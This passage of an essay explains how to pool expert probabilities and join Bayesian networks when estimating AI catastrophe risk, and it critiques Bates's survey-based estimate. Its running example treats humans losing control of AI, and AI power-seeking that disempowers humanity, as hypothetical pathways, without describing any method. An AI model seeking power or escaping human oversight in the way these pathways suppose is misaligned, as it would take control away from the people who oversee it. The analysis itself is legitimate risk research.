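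The rules also differ when an expert gives a catastrophe a probability of zero. If that expert has any positive weight, however small, the logarithmic pool is zero too. In the linear pool, which is a weighted average, that expert only adds nothing to the total. This matters for rare events, because one overconfident expert could remove a catastrophe from a model that uses the logarithmic pool.

In a third approach, a single decision-maker treats the experts' opinions as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. This approach is well grounded in Bayesian theory but hard to apply, because the decision-maker needs a joint distribution over everything the experts might say.

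### Two experts and six steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. A pessimist gives every step a probability of 0.8, an optimist gives every step 0.2, and both think the steps are independent. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.8⁶ = 0.262 for the pessimist and 0.2⁶ = 0.000064 for the optimist.

| Method, with equal weights | Probability of all six steps |
|---|---|
| Average the experts on each step, then multiply | 0.0156 |
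| Linear pool | 0.1311 |
| Logarithmic pool of the full distributions | 0.0156 |
| Logarithmic pool of the two final answers | 0.0047 |

The linear pool gives the same result whether the analyst pools the full distributions or just the final answers. The result of the logarithmic pool depends on how much detail the experts' distributions contain. If the distributions record only the step at which the chain first breaks, the logarithmic pool gives a third answer, 0.0061, from the same two opinions.

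Averaging the experts' probabilities at each step before multiplying gives 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, which is less than an eighth of the linear pool's 0.131. The lower figure is wrong for someone who thinks one expert is right about the whole chain but can't tell which. That person should give equal weight to 0.262 and a number close to zero, which average to 0.131.

The chain rule still works for the pooled distribution, but the experts' weights have to be updated after each step, because each step that happens is evidence for the pessimist, who thought it four times as likely as the optimist did.

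| Step | Weight on the pessimist before the step | Pooled probability of the step, given earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.340 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.260 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.791 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.798 | 0.164 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.131 |

Averaging step by step keeps the optimist's weight at 0.5 throughout, even though the optimist should become less credible if five steps of a catastrophe happen.

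Averaging the steps first doesn't always give the lower answer. If one expert gave 0.8 to the odd steps and 0.2 to the even ones, and the other did the reverse, both would reach 0.0041 for the whole chain, but averaging each step first would give 0.0156. The linear pool is higher when the same experts are pessimistic about most steps.

The gap depends on how many steps the experts disagree on and by how much. In the example network they disagree on a single table entry, and averaging that entry to 0.20 gives exactly the linear pool's 0.0424. If the second expert also put the chance of a failed response in a race at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the linear pool would be 0.0531 and the averaged tables would give 0.0503, about 5% less.

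A similar gap appears in forecasts of the argument in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares the probabilities that superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave to his premises with their overall estimates. Multiplying their median answers for the first five premises gives a probability of about 0.5% that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Their median for the sixth premise was 40%, so the product for all six is about 0.2%, whereas their direct estimate for all six was 1%. Correlated disagreement could make the product lower than the direct estimate, but so could the biases that worried Carlsmith in his own estimates.

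### The expert's identity as a variable

A linear pool of networks with the same structure is itself a Bayesian network with one extra variable. Call it E, for the expert whose numbers are correct. It has one value per expert, and the probability of each value is that expert's weight. An arrow runs from E to every variable whose table the experts dispute, and each such table now contains every expert's version. The joint distribution is

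P(E = i, x₁, …, xₙ) = wᵢ × ∏ⱼ Pᵢ(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ)

and summing over E gives the linear pool.

Adding E to every group in a tree arrangement of the original network gives a valid arrangement of the new one, so the treewidth rises by at most one. In the example network it doesn't rise, because E needs an arrow only to A. This adds a group of three variables, {E, R, A}, while the largest group still has four.

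Treewidth counts variables but not their values, so with 50 experts a table that includes E can be 50 times as large. Inference then takes only as much computation as running the network 50 times. An analyst can also leave E out, run each expert's network separately, and average the answers. Pennock and Wellman recommend keeping the experts' networks separate for linear pools, and mention a working prototype by Ng and Abramson that diagnosed diseases of the lymph system in a similar way. So if exact inference is tractable for one expert's network, it is also tractable for a pool of 50 experts who disagree only about the numbers.

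Summing E out and storing the result as an ordinary network would be a mistake, because E influences every disputed variable and removing it leaves those variables dependent on one another. Pennock and Wellman note that a network for the linear pool alone would generally need a link between every pair of variables. They also prove that computing a single entry in its tables is NP-hard, even when the experts agree on the graph. In the proof, they pool an arbitrary network with one that makes all combinations equally likely, so the difficulty comes from inference in the arbitrary network and would exist without any disagreement.

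Evidence updates the probability of E as it would for any other variable. Each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the expert gave to the evidence. If a catastrophe occurs in the example, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.34 for the first expert and 0.66 for the second, who had thought a catastrophe about twice as likely as the first had. Given the catastrophe, the probability that humans had lost control is 0.57 for the first expert and 0.83 for the second. Averaging these with the new weights gives 0.74, whereas the old weights would give 0.70.

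Whether an analyst averages or updates first can matter more than this. *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets*, a 1992 paper (Matzkevich and Abramson, 2013), gives an example with a cause A and an effect B.

| | First author | Second author | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| P(B given A) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| P(B given not A) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| P(A given B) | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

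If the authors average their answers after observing B, the probability of A is 0.56, as in the last row. If they average the first three rows before updating, it is 0.66, because averaging the tables separately discards the connection between each author's view of A and view of B. The linear pool gives 0.55, close to the average of the updated answers, because the authors gave B almost the same probability (0.62 and 0.63), so observing it hardly changes their weights.

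### Whether pooled dependence is information

The pessimist and the optimist both think the six steps are independent, but in their linear pool, learning that the first step has occurred raises the probability of the second from 0.50 to 0.68. Statisticians have known since at least 1903 that averaging two distributions can make variables dependent even if they are independent in both. They have disagreed about whether a pooling rule should preserve independence.

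There is a good case for treating the dependence between steps as information. Suppose a coin is biased towards either heads or tails, and nobody knows which. The flips would be independent if we knew the bias, but since we don't, the first flip is evidence about the second. Disagreement between experts can work the same way. The pessimist and the optimist may differ at every step because of one assumption, such as how quickly AI capabilities will grow. If an early step occurs and supports the pessimist's assumption, that should raise the probabilities of the later steps.

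The dependence between steps is an artefact if the experts disagree about different steps for unrelated reasons. The pessimist might have studied the engineering behind the first three steps but guessed about the politics behind the last three. A success on the engineering steps would then give little reason to trust the guesses about politics. Using the linear pool means assuming that whichever expert is right about one step is right about all of them, and the fact that one person filled in the whole form is weak evidence for that assumption.

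Lehrer and Wagner (1983), among others, proved in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* that a linear pool can't always preserve independences that the experts share unless one expert gets all the weight. Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, extended this result to rules in which the ratio of two outcomes' pooled probabilities depends only on the experts' probabilities for those two outcomes. Most proposed rules meet this condition. If there are five or more possible outcomes (three yes-or-no variables already give eight), no such rule preserves every independence that the experts share unless it always adopts one expert's view.

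The theorem covers independence between any two events, including contrived ones that no modeller would care about. Pennock and Wellman therefore asked whether a rule could preserve independence between just the variables that the modeller named. No rule can do this if it must also reproduce any distribution on which all the experts agree. Without that requirement, a rule can succeed trivially by ignoring the experts and making every combination of the variables' values equally likely.

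The logarithmic pool preserves a narrower kind of independence. If all the experts agree that a variable is independent of the rest of the network once its neighbours in the moralised graph are known, the pool keeps that independence. It also keeps the six steps independent, because no step has parents. But it can make two independent causes dependent when they share an effect, since experts may disagree more about the effect under some combinations of causes than under others.

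These results show that the common pooling rules can't avoid such effects in general, but not that the linear pool's dependence is always informative. An analyst therefore has to decide which dependences make sense for a particular model. The identity variable allows finer choices than a single rule does. For example, an analyst who thinks technical and political judgement are unrelated can use one identity variable for the first three steps and another for the last three. Each half then has a probability of (0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 0.26, and the whole chain has a probability of 0.26² = 0.068, which is between 0.131 for a single identity variable and 0.0156 for a separate one at every step.

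Even when the dependence is informative, it isn't causal. If somebody deliberately brought about the first step, that would not be evidence for the pessimist's view, and the second step would keep its probability of 0.50. Likewise, a policy that blocks one step gives no evidence that the pessimist is wrong about the others, and it shouldn't be credited as if it did.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

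*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, used a separate expert identity for every step of its widely discussed estimate of AI risk. It put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6%. Its larger claim is that we more likely than not live in a world where this risk is below 3%.

Bates surveyed 42 people, recruited through online forums with an interest in AI risk, about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each time drawing a respondent's answer at random for each step separately and multiplying the six answers together. A forecast could therefore combine one person's view of how hard it is to build safe AI with another person's view of whether humans could contain a dangerous system. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord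 on the apparent absence of alien civilisations.

Choosing an expert at random for each step, independently, gives the same mean probability of catastrophe as averaging the experts' probabilities at each step and then multiplying. The pessimist's and optimist's answers can be mixed in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways, with a mean of 1.56%. In 57 of these mixtures, the probability of catastrophe is below 2%, although one of the two experts puts it at 26%. Mixing experts' answers step by step can therefore produce a large majority of low-risk forecasts.

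How much this affected the survey depends on how strongly respondents' answers to different steps were correlated. Bates calculated the correlation for each pair of steps and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the step about the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), but judged independence a reasonable assumption. One critic thought the test should use the logarithms of the probabilities, because the answers are multiplied. Another suggested a more direct check: multiplying each respondent's own answers and comparing the results with the simulated ones.

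| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn independently for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Missing answers make the comparison slightly inexact, but drawing each answer independently clearly lowered the estimate. Bates put the reduction at roughly half and did not consider it large enough to invalidate the approach, because the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. An analyst can avoid the reduction by drawing all of one expert's answers together, as the AI risk organisation SaferAI does.

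The table also shows that the choice of mean mattered more than the independent draws. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean cut the simulated estimate by a factor of six, and most critics focused on this. If the simulated values are the chances of catastrophe in the worlds we might live in, the overall probability has to be their arithmetic mean, 9.65%. One critic pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability, which is more than the headline figure for all the worlds.

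Another objection concerned betting. Suppose the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. A bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking at the arithmetic mean of 25%, with an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would make the same bet look like an expected loss of $11.

Several critics accepted that the geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to combine forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, it is the equal-weight logarithmic pool, so the essay's 1.6% is a coherent pool of 5,000 invented forecasters. But the essay describes its results in terms of possible worlds, and 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe for someone who believes its distribution of those worlds.

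Bates replied that the geometric mean was only a weak preference and that the distribution mattered more than any average. He compared the problem to a house with a 10% annual fire risk, where the true risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired it and 1% if not. An owner who knew about the electrician would want to find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. That is a fair point about the value of investigating, but a spread of survey answers isn't necessarily a spread of possible worlds. One critic noted that a respondent who is certain that survival depends on a fair coin flip and one who thinks alignment is either very easy or almost impossible would both answer 50%, so the survey can't distinguish them.

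The low estimate also depended on a small share of the answers. When Bates trimmed extreme responses, including the lowest 10% for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to very low answers. If two experts forecast one in a million and 94%, raising the lower forecast to 1% barely changes their arithmetic mean but multiplies the geometric mean of their odds by about 100. This insensitivity is an advantage when deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses are almost the same with either low forecast.

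### Experts who draw different links

Experts may also disagree about the graph. Suppose a new expert thinks that loss of control and misuse cause a race, perhaps because governments respond to incidents by speeding up their own projects. This expert draws arrows from A and B to R, but the example network has arrows from R to A and B. Combining the two sets of arrows would create cycles, which a Bayesian network can't contain.

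Matzkevich and Abramson solve this by reversing arrows. Bayes' rule lets an analyst reverse an arrow from X to Y, provided that each variable also gains arrows from the other's remaining parents. Their algorithm keeps the first network's order of variables fixed and adds the second network's arrows to it. It reverses any arrow that conflicts with the order and adds the new arrows that the reversal requires.

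In the example, reversing the new expert's arrow from A to R adds an arrow to A from B, the other parent of R. Reversing the arrow from B to R then adds no more arrows. The fused network has arrows from R to A and B, as in the original, and an arrow from B to A that neither expert drew. This extra arrow is needed to represent explaining away in the new expert's model. Once we know that a race has begun, learning of misuse makes loss of control less likely to be its cause.

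In a larger case with six variables, Matzkevich and Abramson fuse a network of five links with one of four. Together, the two networks link seven distinct pairs of variables, while the fused network links eight. Both original networks have a treewidth of 2, and the fused one has a treewidth of 3. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its result can depend on which network it starts from, and it doesn't guarantee the fewest possible links. According to Pennock and Wellman, *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* (2013), a later paper by the same pair that dates from 1993, proved that minimising the number of links is NP-hard.

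Fusion decides which links the network has but not the probabilities in its tables. Matzkevich and Abramson suggest that any standard rule, such as a weighted average, could fill in each table. Pennock and Wellman show that the result can then depend on which way the arrows point. In one of their examples, two experts agree on an arrow between two variables, and averaging their tables gives a probability of 0.300 that both variables are "yes". If both experts reverse the arrow without changing their beliefs, averaging their new tables gives 0.333. The linear pool gives 0.36 in either case. They prove that every rule that works table by table has this kind of problem if it respects unanimity and doesn't always follow one expert. Fusion itself reverses arrows, so the final probability could depend on which expert's network the analyst starts with.

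Pennock and Wellman give a procedure for the logarithmic pool that avoids the problem. The analyst moralises each expert's network, keeps every link that appears in at least one of them, and then adds links where necessary to turn the result back into a Bayesian network. An algorithm computes the network's probability tables, working backwards from the last variable, in time that grows exponentially with the largest number of parents any variable has. This is much faster than going through every combination if the combined graph is sparse, but the added links can make the graph dense.

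Combining two simple networks can produce a dense graph. Suppose two experts each arrange the same 900 variables in a chain. If we place the variables in a 30-by-30 square, one expert's chain runs back and forth along the rows and the other's runs up and down the columns. Each chain has a treewidth of 1, but together their links form the full 30-by-30 grid from the previous section. Variable elimination on the fused network therefore needs a table of at least 2.1 billion entries, unless the analyst removes some links and accepts an approximation.

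The analyst can form a linear pool without fusing the chains, by computing the probability of catastrophe in each chain separately, using about 3,600 table entries per chain, and then averaging the two answers. This works however the experts' networks differ in structure, as long as each one contains the variables in the query and the evidence.

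## Joining models of different pathways

Averaging works for experts who model the same catastrophe, but not for teams that each model a different route to it. In the example network, the probability that humans lose control and the response fails is 0.0164, and the probability that misuse occurs and the response fails is 0.0134. Their average, 0.0149, is lower than the risk from loss of control alone. Their sum, 0.0298, is too high because it double-counts the cases in which both happen. The analyst needs one network that contains both pathways to get the right answer, 0.0286.

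Before building that network, the teams have to agree on definitions and a time horizon, identify the causes their pathways share, restate their probabilities conditional on those causes, and settle any disagreement about the causes themselves.

### Definitions and time horizons

Published work on AI catastrophe uses different definitions of catastrophe. Chin includes events that kill several million people or severely disrupt the social and political order. Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asks about more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years, or roughly 800 million deaths. If a team has modelled a smaller event than the analyst cares about, the analyst can keep the team's model and add a step for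 the probability that the smaller event becomes the larger one. Survey respondents disagreed about this step because some expected early disasters to prompt protective measures before deaths reached 10%.

Teams' estimates may also cover different time horizons. Suppose the loss-of-control team's 0.10 in a race covers 20 years, but the misuse team's numbers cover ten. If the chance is the same every year, the ten-year equivalent of the 0.10 is 1 − √0.90 = 0.051. But that assumption may be poor. In the survey, the median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe under rapid AI progress at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Extending the 2050 figure at a constant yearly rate would give about 14% by 2100. It is safer to ask the team for a new estimate over the horizon that the joined model will use.

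### Finding the shared causes

Some shared causes appear in several models, perhaps under different names. Others are unstated assumptions. For example, a team that estimates the risk of misuse "on current trends" has assumed something about how fast AI capabilities will grow, and so has a team that estimates the risk of loss of control.

The survey results support including the pace of AI progress in a joined model. The median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's estimate of total catastrophic risk. For the median expert, that share was about 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

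The pace of AI progress seems to matter much less for other catastrophes. Under rapid progress, the median total risk was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, AI risk was 2% and made up 30% of the total, so the total would be nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. This is only a rough check, because medians can't strictly be subtracted or divided this way. It suggests drawing arrows from the pace of AI progress to the AI pathways, but not necessarily to others such as a natural pandemic.

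The survey is weaker evidence about which AI pathways share the pace of progress as a cause. Respondents gave one probability for all AI-caused catastrophes, so their answers don't show whether pace affects misuse, loss of control or both. In the survey's slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so a network would probably need at least one value for pace in between.

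Respondents also disagreed about where AI risk ends. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every pathway that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI pathways as large risks in their own right. This matters when an AI team and a pandemic team join their models, because both may have included a pandemic that terrorists engineer with an AI system's help. The analyst has to make it a single event, or the joined network will count it twice.

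### Conditional probabilities and conflicting marginals

Suppose the loss-of-control team reports only that P(A) is 0.037, and the misuse team only that P(B) is 0.031. These are marginal probabilities, meaning they aren't conditional on anything else in the model. Given only these, the probability that both events happen could be anything from 0 to 0.031. In the example network it is 0.00247, but no analyst could work this out from the two reports.

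Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, consider one panel of experts on food contamination and another on quality control. If the second panel gives only a marginal probability for its own event, the joint distribution can't be recovered. Smith et al. conclude that experts should agree on the structure first, because it may be impossible to combine their finished outputs.

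Each team therefore has to answer its question at least twice, once assuming a race and once assuming none. This also makes disagreements about the race easier to resolve, because the analyst can change P(R) without changing the tables for A and B. Suppose the loss-of-control team puts P(R) at 0.3 and the misuse team puts it at 0.5. The joined network can hold only one value, which might come from the better-informed team, a separate panel or a pool of both estimates. P(C) is 0.0286 with the first team's value, 0.0450 with the second's and 0.0368 with their average.

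Smith and colleagues describe a similar conflict in models of food security. The weather and the price of oil affect food production, transport and households' access to food, and a different panel may be responsible for each of these three areas. If each panel uses its own forecast of the oil price, no single set of beliefs justifies the combined result.

If the teams mean different things by "a failed response", the analyst should split F into two variables. If both variables keep the example's probabilities and depend only on the race, P(C) rises slightly, to 0.0292.

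### Panels that maintain their own parts

A joined model soon becomes outdated if its builders have to reconvene every expert whenever one panel learns something. Smith and colleagues worked out the conditions under which each panel can update its own part without the others.

One case that motivated Smith and colleagues is RODOS, a European system for managing nuclear emergencies, developed after the Chernobyl accident. It had separate modules for such things as the release from the power plant, the spread of contamination, and the effects on people, animals and plants. The modules came from different groups, and many did not use probabilities. RODOS ended up passing a single list of average values from one module to the next, which discarded the uncertainty. Smith and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop RODOS, warn that this can be very misleading.

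In their alternative, each panel supplies probabilities only for its own area. All the panels first agree on the policies to compare, the form of the utility function that scores outcomes, and the variables and their dependences. The combined system should then give the same answers as one person who had adopted every panel's beliefs and updated them by Bayes' rule. Smith and colleagues prove that it does so if the panels' numbers are sufficient to score every policy and four conditions hold:

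- All the evidence that the system admits is either common to every panel or in the hands of the panel whose area it concerns.
- A panel's own evidence tells it nothing about the other panels' probabilities.
- No other panel has used evidence that would change this panel's probabilities.
- Given the common evidence, uncertainty about one panel's probabilities is independent of uncertainty about another's.

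The last condition can fail even if the events themselves are conditionally independent. In the example, A and B are independent given a race, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08. Suppose both panels are unsure how well AI companies' safeguards work. If safeguards work badly, the probabilities in a race are 0.18 and 0.14; if they work well, both are 0.02. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are still 0.10 and 0.08, whose product is 0.008. But the probability that both events happen in a race is (0.18 × 0.14 + 0.02 × 0.02) / 2 = 0.0128. The panels have missed a shared cause, the quality of safeguards, which should be added to the network.

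New data can also connect panels that started out independent. Smith and colleagues imagine a sample of 100 food items. One panel sees that half were contaminated, while another sees that quality control was inadequate for half. If each panel updates alone, the combined estimate of the probability that an item has both problems is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The full records show both problems in only five items, so someone who saw them would estimate about 0.05. A second theorem shows that panels can keep updating separately only if the likelihood of the data splits into one factor for each panel, containing only that panel's parameters.

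AI incident reports could easily break this rule. A database that records only incidents that caused harm would be evidence about both the triggering event and the failed response, so neither panel could use it alone. Controlled experiments that test one panel's part at a time avoid the problem. Smith and colleagues recommend a protocol for deciding which evidence to admit, comparable to the standards that Cochrane reviews apply to medical studies. The system may then exclude an unpublished study that a panel finds convincing, and Smith and colleagues accept that its outputs will be conservative.

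What the panels exchange can be very brief. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) shows that expected utilities in such systems are usually polynomials in a few summaries from each panel, so a centre can compare policies in real time even when the whole system is huge. In the example, write r for the probability of a race, and a, b and f for the probabilities of A, B and F, with subscript 1 for a race and 0 for no race. Then

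P(C) = r f₁ (a₁ + b₁ − a₁b₁) + (1 − r) f₀ (a₀ + b₀ − a₀b₀).

The loss-of-control panel might run a model with thousands of variables, but it only has to send a₁ and a₀.

### The computing cost of shared causes

The number of shared causes determines how many such summaries a panel may have to compute. Suppose the pathways are otherwise separate and meet only through s yes-or-no causes. Once the analyst fixes the value of every shared cause, the pathways are independent and can be solved one at a time. Repeating this for every setting z of the causes gives

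P(C) = Σ_z P(z) × [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ(z))]

where pᵢ(z) is the probability that pathway i leads to catastrophe in that setting. The product is the probability that none of them does.

The two pathways in the example share R and F, so there are four rounds.

| R (race) | F (response fails) | Probability of the setting | Probability of catastrophe in the setting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.15 | 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.172 | 0.025800 |
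| yes | no | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.14 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199 | 0.002786 |
| no | no | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions again sum to 0.028586.

With s causes there are 2ˢ rounds, which is 1,024 for ten causes and about 1.1 trillion for forty. If solving every pathway once takes a thousandth of a second, ten causes take about a second, twenty take 17 minutes, thirty take 12 days and forty take 35 years. The rounds are independent, so a thousand computers could finish the forty-cause calculation in about 13 days, but every further cause would double the time.

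Forty causes can require far fewer than a trillion rounds, because few pathways depend on all of them. If there are twenty pathways and each depends on three of the causes, the panels need to solve only 20 × 8 = 160 cases. Variable elimination can then combine the resulting tables, and the amount of computation this takes depends on treewidth. It stays small if the causes form loose clusters, but can approach 2ˢ if they overlap densely. It therefore helps to check which pathways each proposed shared cause affects.

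The final variable, "any pathway occurs", adds few table entries if the analyst computes the "or" in stages, as in the earlier example with 100 pathways. Each stage is a two-input gate that combines the result so far with the next pathway. For m pathways, this takes m − 1 gates with eight table entries each, instead of one table with 2ᵐ⁺¹ entries.

Write gᵢ for the probability, within a round, that at least one of the first i pathways occurs. Starting from g₁ = p₁, each gate gives

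gᵢ = gᵢ₋₁ + (1 − gᵢ₋₁) pᵢ.

In a race with a failed response, this gives 0.10 after loss of control and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.172 after misuse. If another team later contributes a pathway with a probability of 0.05, the result after misuse becomes 0.172 + 0.828 × 0.05 = 0.213. Adding the pathway requires one more gate and no changes to the existing tables.

### Asking experts for fewer probabilities

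Splitting a table into gates works when the experts know the logical rule. For other variables, they have to supply the probabilities, and a variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ of them. Joining models makes this worse because each shared cause may become a new parent of variables in several pathways.

Filling in even a small probability table can exhaust an expert. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* considers a variable with three parents that take five values each, which requires 125 distributions. An expert's consecutive answers will mostly be consistent, but keeping answers consistent when they are far apart in the list is almost impossible. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a method that puts each question into words and offers a scale marked with both words and numbers. Using it for part of a medical network about the oesophagus took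 about two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks. The two experts were comfortable with the method, but they tended to read "improbable" as 5% or less instead of around 15%. An error of that size on a single step could cut the estimated probability of a catastrophe by two thirds.

The noisy-OR model reduces the number of questions from 2ᵏ to k + 1. For each cause, the expert gives the probability pᵢ that it would produce the effect by itself. One more number, p₀, covers all the causes that the model leaves out. The probability of the effect is then

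1 − (1 − p₀) ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. With ten causes, the expert answers 11 questions instead of 1,024.

The example's table for loss of control already fits this form, with p₀ = 0.01 and a strength of 0.091 for the race, because 1 − 0.99 × 0.909 = 0.10. If the analyst adds a second cause, the theft of a powerful model, with a strength of 0.20, the probability of loss of control is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.208 with theft but no race. With both, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.909 × 0.80 = 0.28, so the expert doesn't have to consider the combination separately.

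That last figure is right only if each cause works through its own mechanism and the mechanisms succeed or fail independently. It would be too low if a race also led companies to cut the monitoring that would have contained a stolen model. Noisy-OR can't represent a cause that makes the effect less likely, such as a safeguard, unless the analyst redefines the cause as the absence of the safeguard. It also can't represent causes that only work together. In the example, loss of control, misuse and a failed response can't produce a catastrophe on their own, so all three strengths would be zero and a noisy-OR table for C would make catastrophe impossible.

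Some evidence suggests that the shortcut can reproduce experts' fuller answers. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) compares a noisy-OR with a table in which the model's builders had assessed all eight combinations of three causes. The two were almost identical for most purposes. An extended version, in which the causes of a plant's loss of fine root hairs could have several levels, also came close to the assessed numbers. In another case, where the effect also had several levels, ten numbers replaced 54.

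These comparisons test whether noisy-OR matches the answers people would have given, which may themselves be wrong. Plant disorders may also act more independently than the causes of an AI catastrophe, many of which involve people reacting to one another. An analyst can check a particular table with little effort by asking the expert directly about one or two combinations. If noisy-OR gives 0.28 for a race together with a theft but the expert says 0.60, that table needs a separate entry for the combination.

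### Asking about dependence directly

Experts sometimes believe that two pathways tend to occur together but can't name the cause. An analyst can then ask them about the dependence directly. For two yes-or-no events with known marginal probabilities, one more number is enough to specify it. For example, if an expert puts the probability of misuse given loss of control at 0.067, and loss of control has a probability of 0.037, the probability of both is 0.037 × 0.067 = 0.0025.

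Experts can probably judge a conditional probability more easily than a correlation coefficient, because correlations between rare events can be small even when the dependence is important. In the example, the correlation between A and B is only 0.04, but learning of a loss of control more than doubles the probability of misuse. The analyst can also check the limits of a conditional probability in advance. With these marginals, P(B | A) can't exceed 0.031 / 0.037 = 0.84.

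Asking directly about pairs of pathways becomes less attractive as the number of pathways grows. Ten pathways have 45 pairs, and the answers about all of them still don't determine the probability that three or more pathways occur together. A model with a single yes-or-no shared cause needs 21 numbers (one for the cause and two for each pathway) and determines the probability of every combination.

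*ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for prediction markets, where people bet on future events and prices act as probabilities. Its model stays within the pairwise limit, with one parameter for each event and one for each pair (820 for 40 events), and makes no further assumptions about larger combinations. The paper shows that with repeated trading the model converges to the best pairwise approximation of the true distribution. That approximation may still overestimate or underestimate how often many pathways occur together. Exact inference can also still require a lot of computation despite the small number of parameters, since a model that links every pair of 40 variables has a treewidth of 39.

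When people price combinations of events separately, the prices can contradict each other. On Kalshi, a commercial prediction market where dealers quote prices for combined bets on request, Rana and colleagues found quotes that broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. A shared network prevents such contradictions because every answer comes from the same joint distribution.

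### DAGGRE and SciCast

Two American forecasting markets let hundreds of people edit one such network. DAGGRE covered foreign events and ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month, according to Hanson's slides *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2016). Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded both.

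Users could change the probability of an event or a conditional probability, and they gained or lost points depending on how the questions turned out. Suppose the example network were such a market and a trader raised P(A | R) from 0.10 to 0.30. If a race and a loss of control both happened, the trader would gain points in proportion to ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.10. If a race happened without a loss of control, the trader would lose points in proportion to 0.25. If no race happened, the trader's points would not change. The edit leaves P(R) at 0.3, so a specialist in AI control can contribute without betting on whether a race will happen.

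An edit to a marginal probability has wider effects. If a trader raises P(B) from 0.031 to 0.05, the market leaves probabilities conditional on B unchanged and recalculates the rest. Misuse is evidence of a race, so P(R) rises from 0.300 to 0.309. An analyst can use the same update to fit a network to a team's marginal estimate, but should check whether the team also meant to change the shared probability of a race.

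Earlier markets of this kind stored a probability for every combination of outcomes, which limited them to about 20 related yes-or-no questions. DAGGRE and SciCast used a junction tree instead. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a group of 18 SciCast questions about Arctic ice, fish stocks and biodiversity. Listing every combination would have taken over 200 billion probabilities, but the network needed about 1,500, and no group in its junction tree had more than four variables. The methods supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000.

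*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) measured how long the network took to update after an edit. The tests used random networks of 30 to 960 yes-or-no variables, with treewidth capped at values from 5 to 20. Updates were quick at a treewidth of 10 and noticeably slower at 20, while the number of variables made little difference. In a separate simulation on a 37-variable medical network with a treewidth of 4, each update took 0.3 seconds. At eight edits a minute, the system rejected 4% of them because it was still processing earlier ones, and at 30 a minute it rejected 14%.

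The markets also had to track what each trader stood to win or lose in every outcome, so that nobody could bet more than they had. DAGGRE kept a copy of the whole junction tree for each user. *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Laskey and colleagues, 2014) proposed storing only the questions each user had traded on, and SciCast used a simple version of this idea.

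An edit takes little computation if all its variables already appear together in one group of the junction tree. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) works out which trades leave the network's structure unchanged in this way. For other edits, SciCast let users add links, but required a larger bet the more a new link raised the treewidth, and with it the computation needed.

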